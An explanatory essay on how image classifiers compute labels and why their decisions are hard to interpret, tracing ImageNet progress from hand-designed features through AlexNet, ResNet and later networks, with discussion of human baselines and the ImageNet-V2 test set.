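# How image classifiers became accurate and cheap, and what is still not understood about why they give the labels they do

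## What an image classifier computes, and what it means to ask why it chose a label

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "husky", "teapot" or "fire engine", with a score for every label on the list. Phones use classifiers to sort photographs, and medical researchers have trained them to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The standard benchmark is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose contest and test set cover 1,000 classes. Since 2012, when AlexNet won the contest by a wide margin, almost every good classifier has been a neural network, which performs a long chain of simple arithmetic using numbers set by an automatic training procedure. For most of that time the dominant design was the convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position of an image, layer after layer.

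The engineers who build image classifiers can read every number inside them, but they still have trouble explaining why a classifier labeled one photograph "husky" and another "wolf". The nature of this difficulty depends on what the classifier computes, so we start with the arithmetic.

### From pixels to scores

A digital photograph is already a table of numbers. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, with one number each for red, green and blue at every pixel, the table has 150,528 entries. The first layer of the network runs a set of filters over it. A filter is a small grid of numbers, its weights. At each position the program multiplies every weight by the pixel value underneath it and adds up the products. Here is one position in a grey image, where a higher number means a brighter pixel, next to a filter with nine weights:

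```
image patch        filter
10  10  90         -1   0   1
10  10  90         -1   0   1
10  10  90         -1   0   1
```

Each row contributes (−1 × 10) + (0 × 10) + (1 × 90) = 80, so the three rows together give 240. An evenly grey patch gives 0, and a patch that is bright on the left and dark on the right gives −240. The filter measures how sharply the image brightens from left to right. Computing this sum at every position in the photograph is called convolution, and it produces a map of vertical edges. Real first-layer filters cover all three colours, so a 3 × 3 filter has 27 weights, and it uses the same 27 weights at every position.

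Next the program replaces every negative value with zero and keeps the positive ones. This step is called ReLU (rectified linear unit), written ReLU(x) = max(0, x). The 240 stays 240 and the −240 becomes 0. Without this step, a hundred layers could be replaced by one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The second layer's filters then run over the first layer's maps, the third layer's over the second's, and so on. Occasional pooling steps shrink the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each block of four. One filter together with its responses at all positions counts as one neuron.

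The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each label. CS231n, Stanford's computer vision course, describes the whole network as "a single differentiable score function" from raw pixels to class scores. Differentiable means that one can calculate how much a tiny change in any number used in the computation would change the output, and training depends on this.

To turn logits into probabilities the program applies the softmax function. For logits z₁ to zₙ, the probability of label i is

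pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose the list has only three labels, husky, wolf and fox, and the logits are 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. These depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three would change nothing. If the wolf logit drops from 2 to 0 while the others stay the same, the probability of "husky" rises from 0.84 to 0.94, although nothing new in the picture counts in favour of a husky. "Why husky?" is usually short for "why husky and not wolf?", so anyone explaining the label has to specify the comparison. Explanations between people also depend on the comparison. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) gives the example of a mother who wants to know why her son ate his brother's dessert, not whether he was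 hungry.

### Training

A new network starts with random weights, so its labels are worthless. Training needs a measure of how bad they are, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. For the photograph with logits 4, 2 and 1, the loss is about 0.17 if the correct label is husky and about 3.2 if it is fox.

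Gradient descent then reduces the loss in small steps. For each logit, the slope of the loss is the label's probability, minus 1 if the label is the correct one. For a true husky the three slopes are −0.16, 0.11 and 0.04, so a step downhill raises the husky logit and lowers the other two, and most of all lowers the wolf, the closest rival. The chain rule of calculus carries these slopes back through the layers to every weight, and each weight moves a little:

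new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss for that weight

The procedure repeats this over small random batches of images, usually passing through the whole collection many times.

A network could lower its loss by memorising the training images, so researchers keep a separate set of test images out of training and count errors on those. Test errors are a good guide to future errors only if future images resemble those in the collection. Neither the loss nor the test measures how the network gets its answers. If every wolf in the collection stands on snow, a network that detects snow can reach as low a loss as one that detects wolves, and test images from the same source will not reveal the difference. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, traces the demand for interpretable models to such gaps between the score that training improves and what people want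 from the program in use.

### Five questions in one "why"

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used a version of InceptionV1, Google's 2014 ImageNet network, that was deliberately biased to choose between "husky" and "wolf" based on the background instead of the animal. Suppose such a classifier labels a husky on snow "wolf". Someone who asks why could want to know any of five things.

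| Question | A possible answer | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Which pixels mattered? | The lower third of the picture | Cover or alter those pixels and record the change in the logits |
| Which properties of the scene mattered? | Snow on the ground | Compare pictures that differ in one property, such as the same dog on snow and on grass |
| Which internal steps led to the label? | Certain neurons respond to snow and feed the wolf logit | Silence or overwrite those neurons and run the image again |
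| Which training images are responsible? | Photographs of wolves in winter | Train again without them, or estimate the result of doing so |
| Why did training produce such a function at all? | Snow was an easy and reliable guide in that collection | Vary the data, the design or the random starting weights, train again and compare; work out the theory of gradient descent |

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, and much confusion comes from assuming it does. A map of pixel importance can show that the lower third of the image mattered, but not whether it mattered because it is white, finely textured or underneath an animal. Similarly, Colin and colleagues note that knowing a classifier uses an ear does not reveal whether the ear's pointedness or width matters. Explanations that leave out the training data have a different gap. Sarkar compares them to explaining a river's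 course by the motion of its water while ignoring the valley.

Opinions differ on how well anyone understands training. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, regard it as the part people understand best, since fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody understood how these training procedures work or could guarantee in advance that they would succeed on a new problem. The two views are compatible, because a programmer can follow every line of gradient descent without knowing why it produced a network that relies on snow.

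Evidence also varies in strength. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a ladder that comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The paper is about language models, but the ladder fits image classifiers just as well. The lowest rung is association, such as a neuron tending to be active when the label is "wolf". The next is intervention, such as silencing the neuron and finding that the wolf logit falls on average over a set of images. The top rung is for counterfactuals about a single case, such as the claim that this photograph would have been labelled "husky" had the neuron been silent. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. For example, a neuron may be active on wolf pictures because it responds to fur, and play no part in the choice between two furry animals. Counterfactuals are easier to test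 in a fixed classifier than in medicine, because anyone can run the same photograph again with one neuron switched off. But the rerun alone cannot show whether "snow" is the right name for what the neuron responds to.

### A full printout and a birdwatcher

The puzzle is older than the networks. Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, quotes Alan Turing's remark of 1950 that the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant" of what goes on inside it, while still being able, to some extent, to predict its behaviour. For a present-day classifier the ignorance looks paradoxical, because there is an argument that it cannot exist:

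1. Every weight and every operation of the network is open to inspection.
2. Together with the pixels, they fix the label by arithmetic alone.
3. Whoever has everything that fixes a result has an explanation of it.
4. Therefore whoever has a full printout of the network can explain its labels.

The conclusion is false in practice. A person with the printout cannot tell what label a slightly altered photograph would get, or which weights to change so that the classifier labels the husky on snow correctly. The first two steps are hard to deny, so the third must be wrong.

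One explanation for why networks are hard to understand is their size. A first layer with 64 colour filters of 3 × 3 needs about 87 million multiplications for one photograph. A person doing one per second without stopping would take nearly three years to finish that layer. Lipton's strictest notion of transparency, simulatability, requires that a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Large networks fall far short of this, but so do long lists of rules and deep decision trees, as he notes, and a small enough network would pass.

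Size is only part of the problem. A reader with unlimited patience could spend decades following the calculation on the printout, but would only arrive at the label "wolf", which they already knew, and would have to start again for the same dog on grass. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency: functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a system follows, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. Having one does not guarantee having another. Creel observes that in a smaller network, one could trace every neuron's response to a new image and so arrive at the label, but still not know why the network classified the image successfully or how much each neuron contributed.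 People know the training algorithm, but the rule it produced for separating huskies from wolves does not appear on the printout in a form that anyone could state.

Lipton calls a model decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. An image classifier falls short of this because, although its input pixels have such a meaning, a weight of 0.037 between two neurons in the middle of the network does not, at least until someone finds out what the neurons respond to.

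Lillicrap and Kording suggest that there may be no short statement of the rule a classifier uses to choose labels. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without losing, but nobody knows a compact way to evaluate a position in Go. They suspect that recognising objects is more like Go, because a network's weights store many particular facts about the visible world. When they wrote, known methods could not easily shrink an ImageNet network below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the smaller networks were no easier to read. If they are right, any explanation of a whole network that is short enough to read leaves something out, though parts of the network might still have short, accurate explanations.

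Some birdwatchers name warblers correctly at a glance but cannot say how. Few people mind, even though there is no printout of the steps they took. Lipton remarks that humans have none of the forms of transparency he describes, and that people may decide by one process and explain by another. One could object that we should therefore not expect more of a classifier, and for much everyday use the objection seems right. A good record of correct labels is enough for sorting holiday pictures, and Sarkar cites interviews and diary studies in which people rarely wanted explanations from the recommender systems they used daily.

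The comparison overlooks how much other people can predict about the birdwatcher. She will probably give the same name if the bird sits on a car instead of a reed, and her mistakes will probably be between birds that look alike. People know this because their eyes and habits are much like hers. They can't rely on that similarity to predict a classifier, which may have been using the reeds. If the birdwatcher gives a reason, such as a pale stripe above the eye, she may have made it up afterwards. People can test that reason by showing her pictures with the stripe painted out, without scanning her brain or trusting her introspection.

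### Whether opacity is the obstacle

The philosopher Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that people worry too much about the inside of the network. She compares the network to the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin on a checkerboard move whenever fewer than 30 per cent of their neighbours are of their own kind, and the board ends up segregated. We can learn the same things about cities from the model whether it runs on a board or on a computer, and in any programming language, but we need evidence that real people move for such reasons. Sullivan calls a shortage of that evidence "link uncertainty".

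Sullivan then compares networks that are about equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles, and a large body of medical knowledge already connects a mole's appearance with cancer, so doctors can learn from its results. Another predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. It was strikingly accurate, but it picked up on grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, so it reveals nothing about the biological origins its makers hoped to explain. Because these networks provide different amounts of understanding despite being similarly opaque, Sullivan concludes that link uncertainty is the main limit on understanding.

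Sullivan's argument is persuasive about using a model to understand something else, such as cancer or cities. She grants that a black box can hinder understanding of how the model itself works, and the question of why a classifier chose the label "wolf" is about the model. But the two kinds of understanding are connected. To know whether a mole classifier's success is linked to the biology of moles, someone has to find out whether the classifier uses the mole or something incidental in the photograph. Her later paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), argues that higher stakes demand more transparency about the inferences a model makes.

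### Prediction under change

The birdwatcher and printout examples suggest the same working standard, that an explanation of a label should let someone predict how a change to the image or the network would affect the label or its logit. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) adopts a version of this standard for language models, in which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes the aim for vision networks as a simplified model of the network that keeps the cause-and-effect relations relevant to the task.

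Predicting a classifier's labels on ordinary images is too easy to test whether someone understands how it works. If the classifier is right nine times in ten, anyone who can recognise the objects will predict its labels nine times in ten without that understanding. In experiments with 1,150 people, Colin and colleagues guarded against this by making half of the classifier's labels wrong wherever prior knowledge could help. Participants saw five images with the classifier's labels, and some participants also saw heat maps, which score each region of an image for its importance to the label. All participants then predicted the labels of seven new images without heat maps, and they went through this three times. The researchers measured an explanation's usefulness by dividing the accuracy of people who had seen it by the accuracy of people who had not.

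On the biased husky and wolf classifier, people without heat maps ended at 63 per cent and people with the best kind ended at 84 per cent. No kind of heat map helped with two species of fox from ImageNet, probably because the regions that mattered looked much alike in both. The maps that scored best on an automatic test of faithfulness were not the ones that helped people most. An explanation can be faithful to the network without being useful to a reader, as the perfectly faithful but useless printout already suggested.

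A false explanation of a classifier's label can survive tests that change only the image. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a similar problem in systems that describe a language model's internal state in words. A description might say which words activate the state and add that the model is "deciding to soften bad news". The description can score well on the first part alone, with the second part, in the paper's phrase, "riding free": replacing it with a false purpose would barely change the score. Testing the claim about the state's role requires changing the state itself. Likewise, if someone calls a neuron in a classifier a snow detector, testing the claim about its role requires changing the neuron's activity.

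More than one level of description can meet this standard. For example, an account in terms of single neurons and another in terms of large groups of neurons can both pass. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues for judging ways of dividing a network by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, since the best choice depends on the purpose.

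If the classifier labelled the husky on snow "wolf" because of the snow, putting the same dog on grass should change the label to "husky". Adding snow behind a husky that the classifier had labelled correctly should raise the wolf logit. Silencing the neurons that supposedly respond to snow should lower the wolf logit on winter pictures and hardly change it on others. If the classifier still labels the dog on grass "wolf", the snow explanation is wrong, however convincing the heat map looked. If the predictions hold for this dog but fail for the next twenty, the explanation applies only to this photograph.

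## Up to 2017: from hand-designed features to deep networks

The first people to work on object recognition tried to write the rules by hand. *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) divided the job among the summer workers of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Group. They would write programs to measure the colour and texture of surfaces, join similar points into regions, and trace the outline of each region and describe its curves. Hand-written rules would then match the regions against "a vocabulary of known objects". One face of a cylinder, for example, has four edges: a straight line, an outward curve, another straight line and an inward curve.

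Papert's goal for July was to analyse scenes of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders against a plain background. In August the group would move on to cigarette packs with writing on them, and then to tools and cups. Papert asked only for "a significant part of a visual system", so the memo's fame as a plan to solve vision in one summer is a little unfair. But he did expect the system to name objects, and forty years later computers were still so bad at this that a website could use the task to keep out automated programs.

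*Asirra* (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007) presented a CAPTCHA, a test that lets people into a website and keeps automated programs out. A visitor saw 12 photographs of cats and dogs and had to pick out the cats. The photographs came from Petfinder, a pet adoption website with three million of them. People passed 99.6 per cent of the time, in under 30 seconds. The designers expected computers to have at best a 1 in 54,000 chance of passing, "barring a major advance in machine vision".

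A much smaller advance was enough to weaken the Asirra CAPTCHA. In 2008, Golle built a classifier, described in *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA*, that labelled 82.7 per cent of single pictures correctly. A program that labels each picture correctly with probability p, and whose mistakes are independent, passes a 12-picture test with probability p¹².

| Solver | Right on one picture | Passes the 12-picture test |
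|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 0.02% (1 in 4,096) |
| Golle's classifier, 2008 | 82.7% | about 10% |
| Best program in a later contest on Kaggle | 98.9% | about 88% |
| People | 99.97% | 99.6% |

Even a coin toss does better than 1 in 54,000, so that estimate presumably assumed further safeguards, such as a limit on repeated attempts. Without a limit, a program that passes one test in ten needs about ten tries. Golle advised against Asirra's option of giving partial credit, and found that limiting attempts kept the test usable. But a limit could not keep out a program that was nearly as likely to pass as a person, and such a program won a later contest with Asirra's pictures on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions.

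### Descriptors, visual words and a linear classifier

Golle's program used hand-designed measurements of colour and texture, and training only set the weights for combining them. Most good image classifiers before 2012 divided the work in the same way. The best of them on ImageNet worked in three steps.

They began by describing small patches of the image, most often with SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform). For each pixel in a 16 × 16 patch, the program finds the direction in which brightness rises most steeply and the strength of that rise. In the grey patch of the previous section, where every row read 10, 10, 90, the brightness around the centre rises by 80 from left to right and not at all from top to bottom, so the direction is "right" and the strength is 80. The program then divides the patch into 16 cells of 4 × 4 pixels and adds up the strengths in each cell for each of eight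 directions. This gives 16 × 8 = 128 numbers, which it scales to a standard overall size. The description hardly changes if the patch becomes brighter, gains contrast or shifts by a pixel. HOG (histograms of oriented gradients) uses similar sums but lays them side by side over a larger window, which preserves the rough layout of an object such as a pedestrian.

A photograph yields thousands of these descriptors, but the classifier needs a list of the same length for every photograph. Researchers therefore grouped descriptors from many training images into perhaps a thousand clusters and called the centre of each cluster a visual word. The program matches each patch of a new photograph to the nearest visual word and counts how often each word occurs. The classifier then uses these counts to choose a label, much as a person might guess a newspaper article's topic from its word counts. The counts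 ignore position, so shuffling the patches would change them very little. Counting separately in each quarter of the picture restored some information about layout.

Word counts also lose the difference between a patch and the word it belongs to. Fisher vectors keep it. Their main part, for word k, is

Gₖ = (1 / (N√wₖ)) × Σᵢ γᵢ(k) × (xᵢ − μₖ) / σₖ

Here xᵢ is one of the photograph's N descriptors, μₖ and σₖ are the centre and spread of word k, wₖ is the share of all training descriptors that belong to that word, and γᵢ(k) is the probability that descriptor i belongs to it. The sum measures how far, and in which direction, the photograph's descriptors are shifted from the centre of the word, so it is near zero when they scatter evenly around it. A second part measures whether they spread more or less widely than usual. With 256 words and descriptors shortened to 64 numbers, a photograph becomes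 a list of 2 × 256 × 64 = 32,768 numbers.

The last step was a linear classifier, which took a weighted sum of the numbers in the list, with a separate set of weights for each label. Researchers usually trained it as a support vector machine, which means finding the weights that leave the widest gap between images with the label and images without it. Only this step learned from the labels. If the earlier steps gave a husky and a malamute nearly the same list, the classifier had trouble telling them apart.

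The ImageNet contest tested how far this approach could go. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the first contest, in 2010, had 1,000 classes and 1,461,406 images, compared with 20 classes and 19,737 images in the main earlier contest that year. The organisers collected images by querying search engines in several languages, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to vote on whether each image showed the intended object. When the organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

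Each image had only one reference label, even if it showed several objects, so a classifier that correctly answered "apple" for a picture of a strawberry and an apple might be marked wrong. The organisers therefore let each classifier give five labels and counted an error only if none of them matched the reference label. The resulting error rate is called the top-5 error, and random guessing gives a top-5 error of 99.5 per cent.

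Eleven teams entered in 2010. The winners, from the company NEC and two American universities, combined SIFT with another hand-designed texture description and had an error of 28.2 per cent. A Xerox team using Fisher vectors came second with 33.6 per cent, then won in 2011 with 25.8 per cent. In 2012 the best entry using hand-designed features had an error of 26.2 per cent. The organisers had replaced 90 classes with dog breeds that year, so this does not prove that the approach had stalled, but it was no longer improving quickly.

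### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto won the 2012 contest with a convolutional network, AlexNet. Its top-5 error was 15.3 per cent, against the runner-up's 26.2. This usual comparison slightly overstates AlexNet's lead, because the 15.3 per cent entry was also trained on ImageNet pictures from outside the contest. With only the contest's training images, the error was 16.4 per cent, still almost ten points ahead. Both AlexNet scores came from averaging the probabilities of several networks. A single network had an error of about 18 per cent.

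AlexNet has eight layers with weights. The first moves 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels over the image, four pixels at a time, which gives 96 maps of 55 × 55 responses. Four more convolutional layers follow, with pooling steps that shrink the maps until 256 maps of 6 × 6 remain, or 9,216 numbers. The last three layers are fully connected, meaning every output has its own weight for every input. They reduce the 9,216 numbers to 4,096, then to another 4,096, then to 1,000 logits. These three layers hold about 59 million of the network's roughly 60 million weights, so the convolutional filters account for only a few per cent.

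Unlike in the older pipeline, gradient descent adjusted all of these weights to reduce classification errors. Many first-layer filters came to respond to edges at particular angles, as SIFT does, although nobody had programmed them to.

Kunihiko Fukushima had already proposed a layered network of this sort in 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained a small convolutional network to read handwritten postal codes. Russakovsky and colleagues attribute the breakthrough to the large training set, together with efficient code and graphics processors.

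The data mattered because a network with 60 million weights can easily memorise a small collection of images. ImageNet provided 1.2 million training images, and the team added variety by scaling each one to 256 × 256 pixels and training on random 224 × 224 crops and their mirror images. This gives about 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions of each picture. The versions are so similar that they help far less than 2,048 new photographs would, but they do teach the network to label a dog correctly wherever it appears in the picture.

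Graphics processors (GPUs) made it possible to train on all this. Training AlexNet took five to six days on two gaming cards that cost about 500 dollars each. The network was too large for the three gigabytes of memory on one card, so the team split it across both. In 2011, another group's convolutional network had run 60 times faster on a GPU than on an ordinary processor. At that ratio, training AlexNet without the cards would have taken most of a year.

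ReLU also made training faster. Many earlier networks passed each response through the tanh function, an S-shaped curve that flattens towards −1 and 1. At an input of 3, the slope of tanh is about 0.01, so a correction passed back through several such layers almost disappears. The slope of ReLU is 1 for every positive input. The Toronto team found that a smaller network reached the same training error six times faster with ReLU than with tanh.

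Dropout reduced memorisation in the first two fully connected layers, which held most of the weights. For each training image, the program set a random half of the responses in these layers to zero, so no neuron could depend on another particular neuron being active. At test time it used all the neurons and halved their responses to compensate. Training with dropout took about twice as many steps.

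Dividing the ten points among the four makes little sense because they depended on one another. ReLU and the GPUs made a large network practical to train, and the data and dropout kept it from merely memorising its training images. The team expected that faster GPUs and larger datasets alone would improve its results.

### Deeper networks, from 2013 to 2017

Russakovsky and colleagues count 24 teams in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and most of them entered convolutional networks. The following table gives the winning results for entries that used only the contest's training images.

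| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners, hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox, Fisher vectors | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen, a combination of several designs | 3.0% |
| 2017 | Squeeze-and-excitation networks | 2.3% |

The classes changed in 2011 and 2012, but the test images stayed the same from 2012 to 2014, and the error fell by more than half over those two years. The 2013 winner, Matthew Zeiler's company Clarifai, chose its network designs partly by visualising what the neurons responded to. This is an early case in which looking inside a classifier helped make it more accurate.

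In 2014 Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman at Oxford came second with 7.3 per cent. Their VGG networks had up to 19 layers with weights and used only 3 × 3 filters. A stack of three such layers covers the same 7 × 7 area as one layer of 7 × 7 filters. If every layer has C input maps and C output maps, the stack needs 3 × 9 × C² = 27C² weights and the single layer needs 49C². The stack also applies ReLU three times instead of once, so it can compute more complicated functions. But VGG kept AlexNet's large fully connected layers, so it had about 140 million weights.

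Google's InceptionV1 won with 22 layers and a tenth of AlexNet's weights. After a few ordinary convolutional layers, it has nine modules that each run several operations side by side on the same maps. Three branches use 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters respectively, and a fourth applies pooling. The module stacks the resulting maps, so the next module receives fine and coarse information together. Researchers who study the network neuron by neuron usually call the modules mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b.

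Large filters on many maps need many weights, so InceptionV1 first reduces the number of maps with 1 × 1 filters, each of which takes a weighted sum across all maps at a single position. In mixed3a, the 5 × 5 branch takes in 192 maps and produces 32. Applying 5 × 5 filters directly would need 25 × 192 × 32 = 153,600 weights. Reducing the 192 maps to 16 first lowers the total to 192 × 16 + 25 × 16 × 32 = 15,872. At the end, the network averages each final map into one number and applies a single fully connected layer, which removes most of the weights that AlexNet and VGG had. The contest entry averaged the predictions of seven of these networks over 144 crops of each picture. One network using one crop had an error of about 10 per cent.

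Adding still more layers to a plain network eventually made it less accurate. When Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft Research trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, the deeper one made more errors, even on the training images. Memorisation cannot explain this, because a network that memorises does well on images it has seen. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one if 18 of its layers had copied the smaller network and the other 16 had passed their input on unchanged, but gradient descent did not find that solution.

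Their answer was the residual network, or ResNet. It consists of blocks of two or three layers, and each block adds its input back to its result:

y = F(x) + x

Here x is the block's input, F(x) is what its layers compute and y is the output, to which the network applies ReLU. The layers only have to learn the difference, or residual, between the input and the desired output. If a block should leave its input unchanged, training only needs to push its weights towards zero, which is easier than getting several layers to reproduce their input exactly. With the shortcuts, the 34-layer network's top-1 error fell from 28.5 to 25.0 per cent, while the 18-layer network's error barely changed.

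The shortcut also helps corrections travel backwards. By the chain rule, the slope of y with respect to x is the slope of F plus 1, so part of each correction passes through the block undiminished. People often give this as the reason ResNets work, but He and colleagues doubted that vanishing slopes caused the problem in their plain networks, which already rescaled each layer's responses to keep the slopes from vanishing. They knew that the shortcuts fixed the problem but were not sure what had caused it. A combination of residual networks up to 152 layers deep won the ImageNet competition in 2015.

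The winner of the last classification contest, in 2017, added a small calculation to each block. It averages each map and uses the averages to strengthen some maps and weaken others, for instance when the rest of the picture makes a certain pattern more relevant. The winner's top-5 error was 2.3 per cent, less than a tenth of the error in 2010.

### The human score

By 2017, people had been describing image classifiers as better than humans for two years. The human score in that comparison, a top-5 error of 5.1 per cent, came from one person.

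Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test image beside the list of 1,000 classes, with 13 example pictures for each class. An annotator could scroll or search and had to choose five labels. Untrained people do badly, mostly because they don't know which classes exist, so the researchers relied on two annotators who practised beforehand. The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute, with an error of 5.1 per cent. InceptionV1's error on the same images was 6.8 per cent. The second annotator practised on only 100 images, then labelled 258 test images with an error of 12.0 per cent.

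The first annotator made about 77 mistakes in 1,500 images, so chance alone makes that error rate uncertain by about one percentage point either way. The two annotators differed by far more than that, and two people are too few to estimate how much trained people vary. On the 204 images that both had labelled, both were wrong on 2.4 per cent, while InceptionV1 was wrong on 4.9 per cent. This comparison favours the annotators, since somebody would have to know which one to believe when they disagreed. But it shows that the two mostly failed on different images, so a panel might have beaten either of them.

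The first annotator and InceptionV1 both had error rates of around 5 per cent, but they made different kinds of mistakes. Over a third of the annotator's errors were confusions between similar animals, such as breeds of dog, and about a quarter came from overlooking that the right class was on the list. More practice would reduce both kinds of error. InceptionV1 rarely confused breeds. It missed 22 objects because they were small or thin, like an ant on a stem, and misclassified 13 pictures to which someone had applied a photo filter. It also failed on about six drawings, toys or other unusual depictions. None of the annotator's errors were caused by small or thin objects or by unusual depictions.

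*When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) describes a later human test on 1,000 images, in which five experts reviewed the answers of both people and models. A panel is a better basis for comparing people with models because it can also catch errors in the reference labels.

### A second test set

Researchers had also spent years choosing designs and settings by their scores on the same 50,000 ImageNet validation images, so the falling error might have overstated how well the networks would do on other images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test set, ImageNet-V2, in the same way as the old one. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw 48 pictures at a time and selected those that showed a given object. The share of workers who select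 a picture is its selection frequency. For each class, Recht and colleagues chose ten new pictures whose selection frequencies matched those of the old ones.

Every classifier did worse on the 10,000 new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one's top-1 accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent, and AlexNet's fell from 56.5 to 44.0. The top-5 accuracy of the best classifier of 2018 fell to about the level the contest winners had reached five years earlier.

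The fall could have had three causes. Bad luck in drawing the new images was too small, since with 10,000 images it accounts for about one point. Overuse of the old test set predicts that later networks, whose designers had had more chances to tune them to it, should fall further than early ones. The reverse happened. The scores lay close to a straight line,

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

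with accuracies in per cent, so each point gained on the old test was worth slightly more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concede that overuse might have cost all the networks the same amount, which this test would not reveal. But the order of the networks hardly changed, and years of progress on ImageNet were evidently real progress.

The remaining explanation was a difference between the images. Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. When they used only pictures that at least 70 per cent of workers had selected, the average fall in accuracy shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. When they used the ten most often selected pictures in each class, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. Accuracy therefore varied by 14 points across three reasonable ways of picking photographs, as much as it varied across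 the convolutional networks they tested that were better than AlexNet. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder, in some way that matching the selection frequencies had not removed.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found how the harder images had got into the new test set. Selection frequencies were noisy because only about ten workers judged each picture. A picture that 60 per cent of all workers would select has a one in six chance of being selected by at least eight out of ten. The pool from Flickr contained many mediocre pictures, so many of those that scored 80 per cent did so by chance. The original ImageNet pictures had already passed a selection, so one that scored 80 per cent was more likely to be a picture that about 80 per cent of all workers would select. When new pictures were matched to originals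 by score, the new ones were therefore pictures that fewer workers would select on average.

Engstrom and colleagues compare this to sorting coins. In their example, one pile holds rigged coins that always land heads, and another holds fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that happened to land heads each time. These have the same record as the rigged coins, and only new flips can tell them apart. In a simple model of the image selection, the new test set is a mixture of properly matched pictures and ordinary pictures from the pool, in which the matched pictures make up a share n / (n + α + β). Here n is the number of workers per picture, and α and β describe how selection frequencies vary in the pool. With the values used for illustration, α = β = 2, ordinary pictures make up 29 per cent of the mixture with ten workers per picture and 9 per cent with forty.

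Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to another 40 workers. Recht and colleagues had measured average selection frequencies of 71 per cent for the old images and 73 per cent for the new. The second group of workers selected the old images 85.2 per cent of the time and the new ones 80.7 per cent. After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the 11.7-point fall remained unexplained.

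This explains most of the drop in accuracy, and is consistent with Recht and colleagues' view that the new pictures were harder. It undermines the idea that classifiers lose 11 points on pictures that people find just as easy, but classifiers' accuracy still varies widely with the choice of correctly labelled photographs. People's accuracy may not vary as much, because a worker who hesitates to select a picture may still name the object correctly when asked. In a small test by Recht and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, the new images that were hardest for the networks did not noticeably lower people's average accuracy.

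### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually report top-1 accuracy on the validation images for a single network. *MAPS* (2026) lists this accuracy for standard versions that anyone can download: 56.5 per cent for AlexNet, 69.8 for InceptionV1, 76.1 for a 50-layer ResNet and 84.1 for ConvNeXt-Base, a more recent convolutional network. These figures are much lower than the contest results suggest, because they are based on one guess per image instead of five, and on one network instead of an average over several.

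Among networks that learn only from the contest's training images, progress has slowed. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0 per cent for a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and lets each patch draw information from the others. The best earlier results it compares with were 85.4 per cent for a vision transformer and 85.5 per cent for a convolutional network, so two very different designs scored almost the same.

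Much larger outside collections raise the figure further. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3 per cent, a record for linear probing. In this test, researchers train a network on other images, freeze it, and then use ImageNet's labels to train only a linear classifier on the numbers it produces. The 2010 pipeline also ended by training a linear classifier, and the improvement comes from replacing SIFT and Fisher vectors with features learned by a network.

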